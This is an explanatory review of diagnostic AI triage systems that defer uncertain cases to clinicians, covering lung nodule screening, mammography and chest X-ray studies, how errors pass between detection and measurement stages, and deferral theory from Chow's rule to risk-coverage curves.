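# AI triage systems that defer to clinicians: does their accuracy carry over to new hospitals?

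## What a triage system with deferral does, and what must hold at a new hospital

Medical triage means sorting patients by how soon and how closely someone must look at them. Diagnostic AI systems do this using data such as mammograms, chest X-rays or CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images). Many label each case either suspicious or not suspicious. A system with deferral can also leave a case to a clinician without giving a verdict. Deferral is meant to let software handle the easy cases while clinicians spend their time on the hard ones, so that the two together do better than either alone.

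Developers measure how well a triage system with deferral works at the hospitals that supplied their data. Another hospital has different scanners, patients and clinicians, and good results there depend on several parts of the triage process, some of which are not software.

### One scan, from detector to verdict

Lung cancer screening illustrates the stages. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) ran a commercial program from Siemens Healthineers on the first scans of 990 women with a long smoking history.

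When a scan contains one small nodule, a detector first scores how likely a finding is to be present at each location in the images. If the score at the nodule reaches a threshold, the nodule goes on to the next stage. Otherwise, no later stage can recover it. The next stage measures the nodule, in Stockholm by its largest diameter, and a rule compares the measurement with cut-offs. Under the Stockholm protocol, a nodule below 6 mm made the scan negative, one of at least 6 mm but below 8 mm made it intermediate, and one of 8 mm or more sent the woman for diagnostic work-up.

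In Stockholm, two radiologists read every scan and a scan in the intermediate band led to a repeat after 6 to 12 months, so there was no deferral. A system with deferral could use the same cut-offs to clear scans in the lowest band as normal, flag those in the highest as suspicious, and send those in the middle to a clinician.

The program made errors at two stages. It failed to detect nodules in 23 cases that belonged in the intermediate or positive band, and it put another 6 cases in too low a band, giving a sensitivity of 86%. The program missed none of the cancers that doctors had treated by the study's cut-off date. Some of the 29 errors are arguable, because the program measured only solid tissue while the radiologists measured nodules of any density. Under newer European criteria based on volume, all 29 cases would have counted as negative. An error count depends on the reference standard,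 which is the evidence used to decide the truth about a case. Here it was the radiologists' own classification, but it can also be a biopsy, a laboratory assay or later follow-up.

Other systems apply the rule directly to the detector's score. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) scored mammograms from the German screening programme between 0 and 1 and set two thresholds. Exams below the lower threshold counted as normal, exams above the upper one counted as suspicious, and the rest went to the radiologist. They call this "decision referral". They used locked thresholds, chosen on one set of data and kept unchanged for the test data.

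A rule can also use a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. *Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification* describes a system that accepts a nodule as benign without review only if the predicted probability of cancer is under 0.15 and the variance of that prediction is under 0.05. In a simulation on a public dataset, 38.8% of cases met both conditions. The system's "priority referral" group mixes confident cancer predictions with very uncertain ones, so it does not correspond to flagged cases. *AT-CXR* (2025), a system for chest X-rays, can also put uncertain cases through more intensive automated analysis before the decision on whether to defer them.

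### Moving a scan up the list, or off it

The word "triage" covers two quite different uses of these outputs, and an error costs far more in one than in the other.

The milder use of triage only reorders a reading list. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes a program for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The program moves scans with a suspected clot to the top of the radiologist's queue and marks them with an orange alert. The other scans stay in order, and a radiologist still reads them. Time is the natural measure for this use, so *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) measured the time from the end of the scan to the first radiologist's signature.

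Simulations in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) showed that when software reorders cases, patients with a condition it targets can wait less while patients with other conditions wait longer. Flagged cases also move ahead of any the software misses. The review *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) found two studies of triage for brain haemorrhage, and neither made clear how long the missed cases waited or whether the wait harmed anyone.

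The stronger use takes cases away from human readers altogether. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses this use in the United Kingdom, where a device would classify a film as normal and issue the report with no human input. In Spain, a team under Esperanza Elías-Cabot tried something similar in breast screening. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the exams. The trial's abstract, on cancer.fr (2026), reports that workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the share of women called back for more tests also rose, by 14.8%, and failed the trial's test of noninferiority.

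When nobody reads the cleared cases, a cancer among them goes undetected until the next screening round or the first symptom. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers routine use in Germany, the software tagged 154,891 exams in the AI group as normal. Of these, 8,032 still went to a consensus conference, and 20 of the women turned out to have breast cancer. That is a very low rate, but a policy of leaving AI-normal exams unread would have missed those cancers at that visit. The review *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* concludes more generally that software needs its highest accuracy when humans see only what it has marked.

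### A thousand patients at the original hospital

Suppose a system with deferral has processed 1,000 patients at the hospital where its developers built it, and 100 of them have the disease. The prevalence, meaning the share of patients who have the disease, is 10%.

| Output | Diseased | Healthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 2 | 598 | 600 |
| Deferred | 28 | 252 | 280 |
| Flagged | 70 | 50 | 120 |
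| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The patients the software clears or flags are the retained cases. There are 720 of them, so coverage is 72% and the deferral rate is 28%.

Among the retained cases, sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the test finds) is 70 out of 72, or 97.2%. Specificity (the share of healthy patients that the test correctly calls healthy) is 598 out of 648, or 92.3%. Negative predictive value (the share of cleared patients who are healthy) is 598 out of 600, or 99.7%.

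Negative predictive value, the share of X-rays called clear that really are clear, impresses people more than it should because it rises as disease gets rarer. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a sample of 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department, 4 of which showed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The software found 3 of the 4, and its negative predictive value was 99.7%. A program that called every X-ray clear would have missed all 4 and still reached 98.8%.

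Now for the 28 diseased patients whom the system deferred. The 97.2% leaves them out entirely. If clinicians find 90% of the disease among the deferred cases, they find 25.2 of the 28 on average, and software and clinicians together find 95.2 of the 100. Whole-system sensitivity is therefore 95.2%, at the price of 280 cases that need a clinician. If the clinicians find only half, the whole system drops to 84%, and the figure for retained cases is still 97.2%. In general:

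whole-system sensitivity = 70% + 28% × (clinicians' sensitivity on deferred cases)

Specificity is calculated the same way. If clinicians correctly clear 90% of the 252 healthy patients deferred to them, the whole system clears about 825 of the 900 healthy patients, a specificity of 91.6%.

A paper can report excellent accuracy on retained cases for a system that serves its patients poorly. Deferral is designed to remove the hard cases, which raises accuracy on the rest. In the simulation in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, the model was right on 92.4% of lesions with no deferral, on 95.1% of the remainder after deferring the most uncertain tenth, and on 98.2% after deferring the most uncertain fifth, though the model itself did not improve. These figures imply that it was wrong on roughly three in ten of the lesions in the deferred fifth. A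 dermatologist would receive that fifth, and the 98.2% does not measure how well the dermatologist would do with those lesions.

The area under the ROC curve is also higher when only exams with confident predictions are counted. An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. At two hospitals not involved in development, Leibig and colleagues found an area of 0.951 for all exams and 0.982 for those with confident predictions.

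The study also reported the accuracy of the whole system, which matters more. With the radiologists' verdicts on the deferred exams included, sensitivity at those two hospitals was 89.8% and specificity 94.3%, against 87.2% and 93.4% for a single radiologist. These results favour the design, but with some reservations. The developer, Vara, funded the study, the data contained only cancers that screening had caught, and the radiologists had given their verdicts in the past, without using the system.

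### Testing at home and testing away

An internal test uses new patients from the hospitals that supplied the development data, and an external test uses patients from other hospitals. Leibig and colleagues ran both, holding back 15% of the women from six screening sites for the internal test and using two other sites for the external test. In *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) also count a test on later patients at the same hospital as external. Such a test helps detect drift but provides little information about accuracy at a new hospital. De Hond and colleagues consider internal validation necessary but not sufficient for safe use.

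Results can differ between the two tests because of distribution shift, which means that the cases a system now receives differ from those used to develop it. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) lists several causes, including a software update on a CT scanner and changes in the population or clinical practice.

A detector's sensitivity depends on the mix of disease, even when the images look alike. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, tested a commercial clot detector across a health system with 17 facilities. Sensitivity was 86.8%, against 94.9% in the maker's filing with the US Food and Drug Administration. They call that comparison illustrative because the patients, and perhaps the software version, differed.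 Stronger evidence comes from within their own data, where the software caught 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the main pulmonary artery's fork but 72.9% of those in the smallest branches they classified. A hospital that sees a larger share of small clots should expect lower sensitivity from the same software.

A model can also rank patients about as well at a new hospital while its scores become less well calibrated. Calibration is the match between scores and real frequencies, so among cases with a score of 0.2, about a fifth should have the disease. Dahal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, tested a model for abdominal CT at an external hospital and found almost the same area under the curve, 0.87 against 0.88. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency, rose from 0.09 to 0.15. If every score is somewhat higher at the new hospital, the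 ranking stays the same, but with locked thresholds some patients who would have been cleared are deferred, and some who would have been deferred are flagged.

### The five things that must carry over

For the 95.2% and the 280 cases to reappear at another hospital, five things have to hold there.

1. The detector scores must mean the same. External tests with a locked threshold bear on this most directly. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, left the threshold at the factory setting of 0.50 in four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, and sensitivity for fluid around the lung ranged from 69% to 91%. Some hospitals had few positive cases (one had 13), so they treat the range as exploratory.

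2. The measurements must agree with those at the original hospital. A nodule that measures 7.9 mm on one scanner and 8.1 mm on another changes category under the Stockholm cut-offs although nothing in the patient has changed. The evidence comes from comparing the software's measurements with reference measurements on scans from different machines.

3. Uncertainty must still go with error. Deferral helps only if the cases that the software would get wrong are the ones it marks as uncertain, and a model can be confidently wrong about images unlike any in its training data. Laboratory tests on unfamiliar cases probe this link, as do replays of past cases with known outcomes.

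4. The deferral rate must stay near 28%, or the clinicians' workload will not be what the hospital planned for. The rate depends on who comes through the door. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the reported prevalence of disease on chest X-rays, and two hospitals at opposite ends of that range are unlikely to defer the same share of patients. Silent trials, in which the software runs on current patients without affecting their care, and routine use both give the rate directly, and nobody needs to know the true diagnoses to count it.

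5. The clinicians must be as accurate on the deferred cases as the clinicians at the original hospital. Replays of past cases cannot settle this, because they borrow verdicts from people who read hard and easy cases mixed together and knew nothing of any deferral. It takes experiments on clinicians, or prospective trials that follow the deferred patients to a diagnosis.

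## Combining detectors with measurements: how errors pass from one stage to the next

A detector score or a measurement can be wrong at a new hospital, and how much the error harms the final result depends on how the developers combined the detector with the measurements. In a chain, the software measures only what the detector has found. In simple fusion, the final classifier receives the measurements alongside the image features. In gating, the software uses the measurements to scale the image features up or down before passing them to the classifier.

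### Chains, fusion and gates

Like the Stockholm program, a prototype from the company Coreline Soft was a chain of steps. In *Outstanding negative prediction performance of solid pulmonary nodule volume AI*, Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested it on scans from Moscow's lung screening programme. One network finds nodules. A second step outlines each nodule and computes its volume, and a classifier labels it solid, part-solid or ground-glass (a faint haze). A rule then compares the volume of the largest solid nodule with 100 mm³. The main attraction of a chain is that a radiologist can check the outline and the volume. Its weakness is that each step works only from the previous step's output.

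Simple fusion is less brittle, because the classifier can still use the image when a measurement is bad. The measurements are worth adding because image networks tend to lose information about organ size. Many of them cut a scan into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called features, and average the features over an organ. The average does not depend on how many patches the organ fills, so a large spleen and a normal one can give the classifier nearly the same input. Dahal and colleagues call this the "pooling-induced geometric gap".

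JANUS, their model for abdominal CT, uses a gate. For each finding it works in four steps.

1. A separate program outlines the organs.
2. An image network computes features from the region that matters for the finding, such as the aorta for an aneurysm (a dangerous widening of the artery), plus a margin around it.
3. JANUS takes measurements from the same outlines, including diameters, volumes and densities, and converts them into gate values with the formula g = σ(W·s + b). Here s is the list of measurements, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
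4. JANUS multiplies each image feature by its own gate value, and a linear classifier turns the results into a probability.

Each gate multiplies a feature, so a feature of 3.0 becomes 2.64 with a gate of 0.88 and 0.30 with a gate of 0.10. Training starts with b at 2, which sets the gates to about 0.88, so the image counts almost in full until training lowers some of them. A wildly wrong measurement can shrink a feature to almost nothing, but it cannot make the feature larger than it was before the gate. In simple fusion, the same measurement enters the sum directly and can greatly raise or lower the probability.

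On scans from a second hospital, the average gate value for aneurysm fell as the aorta got wider, both in patients who had an aneurysm and in those who did not. So the trained model does not simply close the gate on a false aneurysm when the aorta is narrow. Presumably the classifier had learned to treat some weakened features as a sign of disease. That is legitimate, but it means that a clinician cannot read the gate value as a measure of how far the measurements support the image.

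### JANUS at a second hospital

Dahal and colleagues used MERLIN, a collection of 25,275 abdominal CT scans, and held back 5,082 of them for the internal test. The external test used 2,000 scans from Duke. Its reference standard was the radiologists' reports, and a finding counted as present or absent only if two language models agreed on what the report said. The team compared JANUS with an image network alone and with a fusion model that had the same type of image network and the same measurements as JANUS. These are the areas under the ROC curve at Duke:

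| Findings | Image alone | Simple fusion | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by size | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Defined by density | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fluid | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Chronic changes | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Focal, such as appendicitis | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| All 27 findings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On the internal test, simple fusion and the image network both scored 0.84. At Duke, adding the measurements by simple fusion gave worse results than leaving them out, and the simple fusion model's calibration error rose to 0.22, the highest of any model tested.

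In the table, simple fusion did well on findings that a measurement defines, and for density it was marginally ahead of JANUS. Its loss came from focal findings, where it did poorly because an organ's volume has little to do with the diagnosis. For appendicitis at Duke, the image network alone scored 0.85, JANUS 0.81 and simple fusion 0.53, which is close to guessing. On the internal test, the drop for focal findings was much smaller, from 0.73 to 0.65. So the gate helps mostly by limiting the harm from irrelevant measurements. A hospital that only wants to find aneurysms (0.95 for fusion, 0.96 for JANUS) or fatty livers (0.88 for both) would gain little from it.

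At Duke, the image network gave 357 false positives a probability of at least 0.8. JANUS lowered the probability below 0.5 for 30.8% of them, but for only 2.85% of true positives. This is encouraging, though the comparison somewhat favors JANUS. The 357 cases were included because the image network got them badly wrong, and almost any second model that makes different errors would do better on some of them.

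JANUS gives a probability for every finding on every scan and does not defer to clinicians. A hospital that wanted deferral would have to add its own rule, based on probabilities that were less well calibrated at Duke than where JANUS was developed.

### Multiplying the stages

Multiplying the stages' sensitivities gives a first estimate of the whole system's sensitivity. Suppose a detector finds 95% of clinically important nodules, and the measurement stage puts 92% of those on the correct side of the threshold. If the errors are independent, the system gets 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% right. Out of 1,000 patients with such a nodule, the detector misses 50, the measurement stage puts 76 of the remaining 950 on the wrong side of the threshold, and the system gets 874 right.

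Independence here means that the nodules the detector finds are no easier to measure than the ones it misses. Thick CT slices break that assumption because a small nodule blends with the lung around it, which makes it both fainter and harder to outline. The following figures are invented and are based on the assumption that the errors are independent within each kind of scan.

| Scans | Detector | Measurement | Both |
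|---|---|---|---|
| Thin slices | 98% | 96% | 94.1% |
| Thick slices | 83% | 76% | 63.1% |
| Original hospital, one scan in five thick | 95% | 92% | 87.9% |
| New hospital, all scans thick | 83% | 76% | 63.1% |

At the original hospital the true figure is 87.9%, so multiplying the two averages is off by only half a point and nobody would notice the shared cause. At the new hospital the shared cause lowers the figure by almost 25 points, because both stages get worse on the same scans. Nobody could detect this from a test at the original hospital without splitting the results by slice thickness.

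Slice thickness may not be the most harmful scan setting in practice. Mao, Heuvelmans and van Tuinen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an independent Reader of Risk-dominant Lung Nodules*, varied how the scanner's computer builds the images. According to a trade press summary, *CT kernels determine AI accuracy in lung cancer screening*, 2 mm slices made little difference. A sharp kernel, a setting that brings out edges but also noise, lowered both sensitivity and agreement on nodule type, so one setting harmed two stages. The team made the 2 mm slices by summing neighbouring 1 mm slices, which isolates the effect of thickness well but leaves much thicker slices untested.

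The software itself can also cause errors in both the image network and the measurements. JANUS uses the same organ outlines to choose the region for the image network and to compute the measurements, so a badly wrong outline affects both. Dahal and colleagues tested JANUS with bad measurements by adding random noise of up to 50% to each value, and at Duke it still scored 0.84, compared with 0.77 for simple fusion. But this noise doesn't change the image network's region. The team acknowledge that they simulated corruption instead of testing realistic segmentation errors.

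Multiplying the two stages' percentages gives the exact overall sensitivity when the second percentage counts only the cases that passed the first stage. The Stockholm figures allow this calculation. Grundberg and colleagues count 23 undetected and 6 undersized cases together as "negative AI misclassification". At a sensitivity of 86%, those 29 errors imply a little over 200 cases that belonged in the intermediate or positive band. The detector therefore found about 89% of them, and the measurement stage put about 97% of the found ones in a high enough band. Better detection would have raised sensitivity a good deal there, while better measurement would have added very little.

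### A confident detector and a nodule that measures too small

Suppose a solid nodule has a true volume of 115 mm³, and the detector gives it a score of 0.97, far above its threshold. The measurement stage then underestimates the volume by 20%, at 92 mm³, and a rule with a threshold of 100 mm³ clears the patient. Deferral based on the detector's uncertainty would not send this case to a clinician, because the detector was confident, and it was also correct. For a round nodule, this 20% error in volume corresponds to measuring the diameter as 5.6 mm instead of 6.0 mm.

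A deferral rule can also use the measurement. If volumes may be off by 20% in either direction, any reading between 80 and 120 mm³ could come from a nodule on either side of the threshold, and the software could defer those cases. That catches the nodule at 92 mm³ but gives clinicians more work. The rule only works if somebody knows how large the measurement error is with the new hospital's scanners.

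Comparing the software's reading with a radiologist's is another way to catch such errors. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* modelled pathways in which a specialist radiologist reviews patients when the software and the original radiologist disagree, for instance when the software finds a nodule of at least 80 mm³ and the radiologist reported none. With this lower threshold, a reading of 92 mm³ would count as positive. The review can catch a confident error by either the software or the original radiologist, but it requires a radiologist to have read every scan, so it saves none of the reading time that clearing is supposed to save.

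Screening programmes also repeat scans to see whether a nodule grows. The usual measure is the volume doubling time:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 ÷ ln(second volume ÷ first volume)

If the nodule grows from 115 mm³ to 138 mm³ in 91 days, its doubling time is 346 days, and a common rule calls for referral at anything up to 400 days. If both scans underestimate the volume by 20%, the error cancels in the ratio and the doubling time is still 346 days. If only the second scan underestimates it, by 5%, the doubling time becomes 481 days and the nodule is classed as slow-growing. Two different scanners, or two settings on one scanner, could easily produce that error. The patient in the example would never get a second scan to measure growth, because the rule has already cleared the first one.

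*AI performance for nodule volume doubling time in the follow up* tested growth measurement on 939 follow-up scans from the UK lung cancer screening trial (UKLS). At three months, the software wrongly called 1 of 11 positive cases negative, while human readers did so in 18.2% to 63.6% of cases. One more error would have doubled the software's error rate, so the result is promising but weak evidence.

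### Nodule volume as the first reader

In AI-first reading, the software reads every scan first and clears those with no solid nodule of 100 mm³ or more. A radiologist reads the rest. Like deferral, this reduces the number of scans radiologists read, but it selects those scans by nodule size, not by the software's uncertainty. The studies in Moscow and the UK tested this workflow on old scans, so no patient went without a radiologist's reading because of them.

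Lancaster and colleagues studied 283 people in Moscow, each with at least one solid nodule. A panel measured the largest nodule at 100 mm³ or more in 83 people. The software wrongly classified 8 of these people as negative, which compares well with the five radiologists, who each missed between 4 and 35. It also wrongly classified 53 people as positive, more than any of the radiologists did. This was an external test because the software was trained on LUNA16, a public collection of 888 scans, and not on data from Moscow.

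In four of the eight wrong clearances, the software found the nodule and correctly measured its solid part at 100 mm³ or more, but then labelled the nodule part-solid, which took it out of the rule for solid nodules. So at least half of the wrong clearances came from the labelling stage, which neither a detection test nor a volume test would have covered. *ESR Essentials*, which sets out the recommendations of the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, notes that volumetry is not well studied in subsolid nodules (the part-solid and ground-glass ones), which makes errors in the type label more concerning.

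The Moscow study is also somewhat reassuring about the 115 mm³ example. The software measured 12 nodules at between 90 and 100 mm³, and the panel agreed that all 12 were below 100, so the errors in that study did not come from nodules measured just under 100 mm³. But the study excluded anyone who developed lung cancer within two years of the scan, so it can't be used to estimate how many cancers the rule would have cleared.

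*Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study* (Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested software on 1,252 baseline scans that came with tissue diagnoses. The software detected all 31 cancers found in that round but classed one as negative because it measured below the 100 mm³ threshold. The paper concludes that AI-first reading "does not lead to missed lung cancers". That is true of the detection stage, but as a first reader the software would have cleared the patient with that cancer without a radiologist opening the scan. Detection and the threshold together therefore caught 30 of 31 cancers, or 96.8%. If the nodule really was that small, the threshold caused the miss, since a perfect measurement would have given the same result.

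The negative predictive value in the same study was 99.8% when the reference standard was a cancer diagnosis and 92.0% when it was the reading of an expert panel. About 8 in 100 of the scans that the software classified as negative therefore contained a nodule that the panel wanted to follow or investigate, though very few of these nodules were cancers at baseline. The software could save up to 79% of the reading workload by the study's estimate, but a programme has to decide which of the two predictive values matters to it.

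Benign nodules along the fissures between the lobes of the lung can exceed 100 mm³, so they could have reduced that saving. *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* found that in the UK trial these nodules were the only reason for referring 1.9% of participants to a radiologist, and that none of the 57 typical ones was malignant. The products on the European market, more than ten according to *ESR Essentials*, are cleared to assist radiologists but not yet to decide which scans radiologists read.

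### Tri-Reader, TRIA and DeferredSeg on images from elsewhere

Three other systems have been tested outside their development data, but only DeferredSeg ever defers. Tri-Reader proposes nodules for people to annotate, and TRIA labels every X-ray normal or abnormal.

In Tri-Reader (Tushar and Lo, 2026), later stages can keep candidates that an earlier stage left in doubt. After a program removes everything outside the lungs, two detectors search the scan. A candidate that both find goes on the final list with a confidence of 1.0. If only one finds it, two classifiers estimate how likely it is to be malignant, and an average of at least 0.10 puts it on the list with a confidence of 0.5. Any remaining candidate is listed with a confidence of 0.2 if its averaged detector score reaches 0.20. Tushar and Lo chose these thresholds on American scans. The two detectors share an architecture and four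 training datasets, so they probably miss some of the same nodules, and a nodule that both miss never reaches the later stages.

The comparison between Tri-Reader and a single standard detector used average sensitivity over seven settings, ranging from one false alarm in eight scans to eight per scan. Tri-Reader scored 0.05 and 0.06 higher on two American test sets, and 0.73 against 0.63 on 2,032 scans from five centres in China. On 155 scans from Portugal it scored slightly lower, 0.47 against 0.51, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Tri-Reader produced far fewer candidates per scan on every test set, about 11 instead of 19 in Portugal.

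With the same software, the advantage grew in one country and vanished in another. Differences between the scans explain only part of this. The Chinese collection had one nodule per scan and focused on nodules of uncertain nature, many of them between 10 and 20 mm. In the Portuguese data, the nodules that Tri-Reader missed averaged 4.1 mm, and those it found averaged 6.5 mm. Radiologists had also labelled the datasets under different conventions. An external result like this depends on the software, the patients and the annotators together, and Tushar and Lo sensibly did not try to harmonise the reference standards afterwards.

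The confidence tiers would be a poor basis for ruling out malignancy, because in the Chinese collection 66.7% of the candidates in the lowest tier were malignant, compared with 81.2% in the top tier.

TRIA is a commercial system for chest X-rays from the Brazilian company NeuralMed. Its first stage draws a mask around the lungs and the structures between them, and its second stage looks for abnormalities inside the mask, on an image shrunk to 75 × 75 pixels. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025), Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues tested TRIA on 1,045 X-rays from a teaching hospital in São Paulo that had supplied no training data. NeuralMed funded the study and employs several of its authors, but hospital researchers selected the cases.

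In the main result, a rule that adds up the scores of all the detectors reached a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 86.1%. These figures are optimistic because Castilla and colleagues chose the threshold for that sum on the test X-rays themselves, to get the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. The rule in the commercial product reached a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 68.5%. It used categories defined in advance, which makes it much closer to a test with a locked threshold.

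The study's X-rays also included an unusually high share of abnormal ones (477 abnormal and 568 normal). In surveys of new client sites, the company found about one abnormal X-ray for every five normal ones. At that ratio, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 X-rays would include 167 abnormal ones. The commercial rule would flag 154 of these and about 262 normal ones, so only 37% of its flags would be correct, compared with 71% in the study.

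TRIA's detectors work in parallel rather than in a chain, so one can catch a case that another misses. The opacity detector missed 38 cases, but TRIA still flagged the X-ray in 25 of them because a general abnormality detector or a detector for another disease responded. The mask has no backup, so if it cuts off part of a lung, every detector loses that part.

*DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves deferral into the stage that draws outlines, where the error with the 115 mm³ nodule occurred. The system defers pixels rather than patients, choosing for each pixel between its own outline and an expert's. Training raises the score of whichever source has the pixel right, so the system can learn to defer the blurred edge of an organ and keep the obvious middle. In the intended use, an expert would correct only the deferred regions.

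They tested under shift on 50 prostate MRI scans from four centres, leaving each centre out of training in turn. They measured results with the Dice score, which is 100% when two outlined areas coincide and 0% when they do not overlap.

| | Ordinary test | Centre left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation model with no deferral | 86.2% | 84.3% |
| DeferredSeg with one expert | 97.1% | 86.1% |
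| Pixels deferred to the expert | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The figures for the left-out centres are averages over the 50 scans. The model without deferral lost about 2 points. DeferredSeg lost 11, and its gain from the expert shrank from about 11 points to less than 2. It also deferred half as many pixels on these unfamiliar images, although its own work was no better. This failure matters most for any system with deferral, and it would be hard to spot in use because a falling deferral rate looks like an improvement.

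The comparison is loose because the ordinary test used other scans and leaving out a centre also leaves less data to train on. With three experts to choose from, DeferredSeg deferred 5.7% of pixels at the left-out centres and scored 92.5%, so more deferral recovered much of the loss. However, Tian and colleagues simulated the experts on this dataset by giving them set error rates, so an unfamiliar scanner could not make them less accurate.

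### Testing the whole and testing the parts

An end-to-end test compares the final verdict with the reference standard. It measures the accuracy that matters to patients, but it can hide two errors that cancel. *Translating potential improvement in the precision and accuracy of lung nodule measurements* simulated radiologists measuring nodules with the help of AI. In the simulation, the radiologists found more cancers but also put more healthy people under monitoring, because the assisted measurements were too large. Oversizing nodules has the same effect as lowering the size threshold. Software that misses nodules and oversizes the ones it finds can therefore still have a respectable sensitivity. If the vendor then corrects the sizes in an update, sensitivity drops, and the hospital could not have foreseen this from the old end-to-end result.

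The review *Clinical Scores, Biomarkers and IT Tools in Lung Cancer Screening* points out that the right size threshold for recalling a patient depends on the volumetry software, so the same 100 mm³ limit may be stricter in one program than in another.

Tests of single stages find these biases, but they usually use cleaner input than the stage gets in practice. A measurement stage that does well on nodules outlined by radiologists may do worse on the detector's output. By contrast, Castilla and colleagues report no separate accuracy for the mask in the TRIA study, so if sensitivity fell at another hospital, the published figures would not help identify which stage to repair.

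The best argument for building a system in stages is that one stage can be repaired without changing the others. The classic example is a system for OCT scans, which are cross-sections of the retina made with light, published by De Fauw and colleagues in 2018. Its first network turned a scain into a map of tissues, and its second used only that map to suggest how urgently the patient needed referral. The system made a suggestion for every scan and did not defer to clinicians. To adapt it to a different type of scanner, the team had to retrain only the first network, because a tissue map represents the same thing whichever scanner took the image.

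That works only where the first stage passes on nothing that depends on the scanner. TRIA's second stage receives the X-ray itself, cropped by the mask, so an unfamiliar machine affects both stages and retraining the first would not be enough. JANUS is an intermediate case, because its measurements should survive a change of scanner better than its image features do. A hospital can tell these cases apart if the end-to-end test also keeps the intermediate results. The UK study kept them for its cancers, so we know that the software found the thirty-first cancer before the rule cleared it.

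## What theory says about a deferral rule when the patients change

Developers set the thresholds of a deferral rule using data from past patients, and statisticians worked out long ago how to do that well. Most of their results hold only if future patients resemble past ones. If they don't, the rule's performance depends on how the patients differ.

### Chow's rule

The basic result comes from work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) assigned losses to misreading a character, rejecting it (leaving it unread) and reading it correctly, then looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The solution, now known as Chow's rule, is to defer a case when the expected loss from an error is at least as high as the loss from deferral. Papers in this tradition usually call deferral "rejection" or "abstention".

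The deferral rule is easy to derive when there are only two possible verdicts, clear and flag. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, and assign a loss of 1 to every error and c to every deferral. The expected loss is then p for clearing the patient, 1 − p for flagging, and c for deferring. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule that minimizes this loss, which is to clear when p is below c, flag when p is above 1 − c, and defer in between.

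A missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm, so a medical version needs a separate weight for each error. Suppose a missed disease is 20 times as bad as a deferral, and a false alarm is 2.5 times as bad as a deferral. If a patient has the disease with probability p, clearing them does as much harm on average as 20p deferrals, so clearing is better than deferring when p is below 5%. Flagging them does as much harm on average as 2.5 × (1 − p) deferrals, so flagging is better than deferring when p is above 60%. The thresholds are set by how the hospital weighs these harms, and they stay at 5% and 60% wherever the weights are the same.

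Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities p are known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls "impossible in practice". *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow also assumed complete knowledge of how common each class is. When the probabilities are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), which proposes a separate threshold for each class.

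Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that if the probabilities are correct, the error rate follows from the deferral counts alone. This would be very convenient at a new hospital, which can count deferrals from the first day but may wait months for diagnoses. In the version with equal error costs, lowering c from 0.20 to 0.19 widens the deferral band a little. Each newly deferred case had a 19% to 20% chance of error, so deferring 100 of them removes about 19 or 20 errors. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without any diagnoses. But the calculation works only if cases given a 19% chance of error would be wrong 19% of the time at that hospital, which nobody knows yet.

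### The risk-coverage curve

People rarely agree on how heavily to weigh a missed cancer, so many researchers draw a risk-coverage curve instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines this curve as the selective risk (the software's average loss on retained cases) at each level of coverage. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate on retained cases. In the 1,000-patient example, the software is wrong on 52 of its 720 retained cases (2 missed patients and 50 false alarms), so selective risk is 7.2% at 72% coverage. Other thresholds give the other points on the curve.

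*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose an operating point. A developer can cap the error rate and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. A hospital that can spare only two radiologists would have to fix the coverage.

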